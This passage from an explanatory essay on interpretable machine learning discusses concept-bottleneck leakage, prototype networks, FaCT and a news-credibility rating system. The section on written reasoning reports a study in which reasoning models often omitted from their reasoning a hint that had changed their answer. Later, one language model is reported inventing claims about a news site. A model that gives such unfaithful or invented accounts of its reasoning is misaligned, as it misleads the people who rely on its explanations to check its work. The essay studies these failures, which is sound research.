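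Alshami and colleagues compared six versions of the concept bottleneck. Versions that passed on only yes/no concepts had almost no leakage, and versions that passed on soft scores had more. But on a set of photographs with only 40 labelled parts for 158 classes, the yes/no versions chose the right class 9% or 10% of the time, compared with 71% to 75% for the soft versions. All six predicted the parts with at least 98% accuracy. A classifier given the true parts reached only about 12%, so most of the soft versions' correct answers must depend on information that the 40 part names do not convey.

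### Red wings that nobody can see

Yes/no concepts do not always solve the problem. In the standard bird data, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, even if a wing is hidden or a particular bird lacks the typical colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A model with 95% concept accuracy must therefore be predicting attributes that the annotators did not see, most likely because it has recognised the species. It would then be inferring a concept such as a red wing from the species and using that concept to predict the species.

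Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the annotators' records alone. The best identified the species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of published concept models is over 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because each photograph had only one annotator and the annotators made mistakes. Still, the gap is too large for the named concepts to explain.

The concept embedding model, a popular variant, keeps a list of hidden numbers behind each concept score. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on the per-photograph labels, it identified 67.5% of the species. A simple classifier given only the model's displayed scores identified 52.2%. The displayed reasons therefore seem to be only part of what the model uses.

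They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Someone checking the concept scores would hardly notice that the part had been blurred, yet blurring it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

Restricting each score to a small patch of the image only partly solved the problem. The scores then responded strongly to blurring, but when all images of a species had the same training labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

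Alshami and colleagues found a related weakness using artificial images in which one attribute of a bird had been replaced by another. No version detected the new attribute more than 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. They also measured how much of each concept's heatmap fell on the right part of the bird, but that result is hard to interpret because, for the basic version, the share ranged from 22% to 65% depending on the post hoc method used to draw the heatmap.

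The X-ray model has better labels, because radiologists assessed each image separately and use the same features to assign the grade. Even so, when Koh and colleagues replaced the concept scores in one jointly trained model with the true values, its errors grew slightly. That model had been trained with little weight on concept accuracy, and its scores evidently no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

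### Is leakage always a fault?

According to Saralajew and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and for corrections to work, provided that it keeps the leakage in the right place. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts.

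This is a reasonable defence of the model's accuracy but a poor one of its explanation. In the lending example, ignoring heavy debts would lead to worse loans, but an applicant with heavy debts would never learn about the one fact she could act on. The obvious remedy is to add debt to the concepts. If nobody can name the missing information, a separate "other factors" score would at least show that it exists. Koh and colleagues discuss a similar side channel, but warn that it makes correcting a concept less clear-cut, because the channel may also carry information about that concept.

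Some designs also leak less than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its class, and then retraining the model. If the model still predicts the class well, it must be passing the information through in some other way. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage, while a design that uses no human concept labels leaked strongly.

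Corrections work better in some low-leakage designs than in others. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty on unnecessary information, and their accuracy rises steadily as a simulated user corrects more groups of concepts. Models with yes/no concepts start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly at first. They become accurate once the user has corrected most of the concepts, but few real users would have the patience to correct that many.

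A person can easily predict the decisions of a bottleneck with two concepts and a short formula. The bird model needs a sum of up to 112 terms for each species, and Koh and colleagues did not test whether people could follow it. Leakage also undermines the table of concepts that Barbiero and colleagues use to check a user's predictions, because the two applicants with guarantors would share a row but get different decisions.

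### Comparison with stored examples

A prototype network gives reasons of the form "this part of the image looks like that part of a training image". It usually works as follows:

1. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers.
2. It compares these lists with stored lists, called prototypes, which represent patches from training images.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best match.
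4. It adds up the similarities, with a weight for each class, and chooses the class with the highest total.

The model therefore uses the similarities to produce its answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that comparisons with prototypes can serve as the concepts in their formula.

The network decides that one image "looks like" another by comparing lists of numbers, so a reader who sees only the pictures can misjudge why they matched. A lender's network might match our applicant's guarantee letter to a stored one because both have the same bank's letterhead. A clerk who saw the two letters side by side could easily assume that the signatures had mattered. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, showed that what a prototype network treats as similar can differ from what people see as similar. Specially made changes to images misled the network,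 and so did the traces left by ordinary JPEG compression.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite that paper among several that question whether such explanations are faithful. They also object that prototype networks show the matching area only approximately, as a crop or an enlarged heatmap. The numbers for one patch can depend on much of the surrounding image, so the highlighted area may leave out what produced the match.

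Studies with people are not encouraging either. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation, two of them based on prototypes, with nearly 1,000 participants. People's judgments of similarity differed from those of the prototype models. The explanations also led people to trust incorrect predictions, and did not help them enough to tell which predictions were correct. The best result is still the uncertain gain that Hase and Bansal found with similar examples from a prototype network.

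### Contributions that add up

FaCT, short for "faithful concept traces", is designed to make every part of the explanation exact. It combines two existing techniques. The network's layers are of a type called B-cos, which multiply their input by a table of weights that changes with the image. A sparse autoencoder between two of these layers rewrites the network's internal numbers as a mixture of concepts. It uses at most 32 concepts at each position in the image, from a set of 8,192 or 16,384.

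The later layers receive only this mixture. The score for a class is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. When the model mistook basketball for volleyball, concepts such as the ball and the jerseys had added to the scores for both classes.

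These concepts take part in the decision. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance. The method lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But the weights depend on which concepts are present, as they do in a self-explaining network. Removing "yellow" could change the other contributions too, so the bus's score would not necessarily fall by 4.3%. In one of the middle layers, a few concepts also contributed to every decision, so they don't explain why the model chose one class rather than another.

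FaCT's concepts don't come with names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a separate program to suggest some and chose the best of three suggestions for each concept. The names "balls" and "jerseys" fit well. But the program also produced "rugby" for a concept they describe as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for one they describe as limbs. A reader who saw only the names would misunderstand those two concepts.

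In the FaCT study, 38 volunteers also looked at ten images for each concept and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than the individual channels of the original network. Adding heatmaps raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point. However, the chart of this effect covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. The volunteers were divided into ten groups of about four, so some of those low averages were probably due to chance and would have risen even without heatmaps.

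Nobody in the study predicted or checked a classification. The ratings show that people found a meaning in the pictures, but not that it was the right meaning or that they could use it to follow a decision.

### Reasons in sentences

A language model can output a class and a fluent justification for it. It writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it but nothing after it, so an explanation written after the answer "reject" cannot have influenced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but so can anything in the prompt, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

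Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

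Several generations of models have appeared since then, so these percentages may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026. The method is still good because it compares the text with a known cause of the answer. A lender could add an irrelevant remark to an application and, whenever the remark changes the decision, check whether the justification mentions it.

Written reasoning can help someone check an answer even if it is not a full record of how the model reached it. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how its author thought of it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make such checks easier. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, divided its solutions to maths word problems into self-contained steps with labels such as "goal" and "premise". Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, and could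 correct any that were wrong.

In the experiment, 80 people judged whether the model had solved four problems correctly. It had got two right and two wrong. One group saw the new format and the other saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correct judgments | 62% | 68% |
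| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the differences in correct judgments and in the last row could be due to chance. The last row is based on the number of people whose corrections Schröppel could analyse. The new format may not have made people worse at checking, but there is no sign that it made them better. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored 50%, so neither group did well. The new solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out their benefits.

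### A news-rating system with both kinds of reason

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a system that rates the credibility of news sites as low, medium or high. It combines written justifications with a decision tree. The system never learns the name of the site, only the text and dates of its articles, and it works in four steps:

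1. Llama 3.3 70B labels each article in four ways: whether it is factual, mixed or misleading, whether it is biased, whether it is propaganda, and whether its title is deceptive. It adds a short justification to each label.
2. Each article gets a weight of 1/(r − y + 1), where y is its year and r is the year of the site's newest article.
3. The system adds up the weights for each label and converts them to shares.
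4. A decision tree with five levels turns the shares into a rating.

The system agreed with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, in 88% of cases. Eldifrawi and colleagues argue that the system offers insight because each module justifies its labels and the final classifier is interpretable. They also say they did not evaluate the quality of the justifications.

A person can trace part of how one of their errors arose. The site act.tv had five articles in the data, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The new article has a weight of 1 and each old one has a weight of 1/10, for a total of 1.4, so the new article accounts for 1/1.4, or 71%, of the site's factuality shares. The model labeled it factual instead of mixed, which moved the site's rating from medium to high. Anyone with the labels and dates can repeat this calculation, follow the tree to its leaf, and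 see that this one label determined the rating. The path may still include tests that were unnecessary for the rating, as tree paths often do.

A reader can trace a site's rating back to the language model's labels, but nothing in the system shows how the model got from an article to the label "factual". The model's explanation is not a reliable guide, because the prompts ask for the label first and the explanation comes too late to affect the label. The tree never receives the explanations either, so deleting them all would leave every site's rating unchanged.

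The labels are fairly good. On 100 articles, they correlated between 0.82 and 0.96 with the majority view of three postgraduate students. But a correct label can come with a bad reason. Eldifrawi and colleagues give an example from a separate test, in which language models rated sites by name alone. Llama correctly rated one site as low, but its stated reason was that it could find no information about the site. Another model, Gemma, invented claims that the same site was an established charity and had a good rating from a charity watchdog.

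An editor can correct this system as they would a concept bottleneck. Changing the label of the 2025 article from "factual" to "mixed" moves 71% of the weight, and the tree then gives a new rating, which confirms that the label mattered. To test a justification, the editor would have to change the article instead. If the justification for labelling an article biased is a loaded phrase, the editor can remove the phrase and run the module again. If the label stays the same, the phrase was not needed for it, even if the explanation sounded convincing.
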